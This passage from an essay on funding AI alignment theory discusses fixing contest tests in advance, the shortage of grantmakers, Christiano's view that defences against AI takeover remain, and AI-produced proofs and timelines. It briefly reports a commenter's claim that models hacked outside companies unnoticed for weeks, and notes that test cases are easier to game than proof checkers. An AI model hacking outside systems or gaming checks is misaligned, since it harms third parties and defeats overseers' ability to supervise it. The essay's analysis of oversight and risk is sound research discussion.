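The funder should also fix the details of each test in advance. After Phase 1 of ARC's contest, for example, the organisers changed the networks to a shape that suited ARC's methods better. They were open about the change, and the new shape is a fair test of ARC's theory about width and depth. But if a funder let every programme adjust its tests in this way, the funder might never see a programme fail.

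Someone competent also has to judge the results. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and very few advisers who can vet the projects. The post advertises grantmaking jobs at Coefficient Giving, so it may overstate the shortage. If it is right, people who can tell whether a theory is any good are scarcer than money, and funding theory need not mean less money for practical work.

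### Today's defences and automated proofs

Christiano doesn't expect existing AI systems to take over. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, he says a few lines of defence remain before these systems pose a significant risk, though it isn't clear how long those defences will last.

If those defences could fail as models improve, the absence of a takeover so far is weak evidence that the labs' methods will work on stronger models, and a backup is more valuable. But Christiano also thinks that companies could significantly reduce the risk by putting much more effort into existing methods. In the same discussion, a commenter complained that developers had taken weeks to notice their models hacking several outside companies. Better supervision could prevent that sort of failure without any new theory.

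AI systems have also begun to do some of the mathematics that alignment theory needs. OpenAI's models have improved one of Kosoy and Pathak's algorithms and refuted one of ARC's conjectures. Infra-Bayesianism may gain the most from proofs becoming easier to produce, because its agenda already contains many well-defined problems.

Automation also makes theorists more dependent on labs. ARC is hiring someone to automate its research, and the job includes securing access to models and computing power. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but the model that refuted ARC's conjecture was internal to OpenAI, and most outside groups have no access to internal models.

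Making proofs easier to produce doesn't settle what to prove. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and Kosoy's first formal version of her conjecture about agents' goals was false. An AI might have found that error sooner, but people would still have to decide whether a corrected statement describes the systems they are worried about. Christiano warns that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance, and that people may be unable to understand it quickly enough to trust it.

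ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* sets out plans for open-source tools that let many AI agents produce formally verified work. Dalrymple expects labs to want such tools because they need hard tasks for training new models, and a proof checker is much harder to game than a set of test cases. Well-posed problems in alignment theory could also reach labs as training tasks. Outside funders would then pay mainly for people to state the problems, and the labs' models would do much of the proving.

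The same progress in AI leaves less time to finish a theory. ARIA gave shorter timelines as one reason to seek results sooner. Suppose a theory needs five years of deciding what to prove and 20 years of proving it. If AI makes the proving 20 times faster, the total falls from 25 years to six. That would be soon enough if dangerous AI were 15 years away, but a year too late if the same advances meant it was only five years away.
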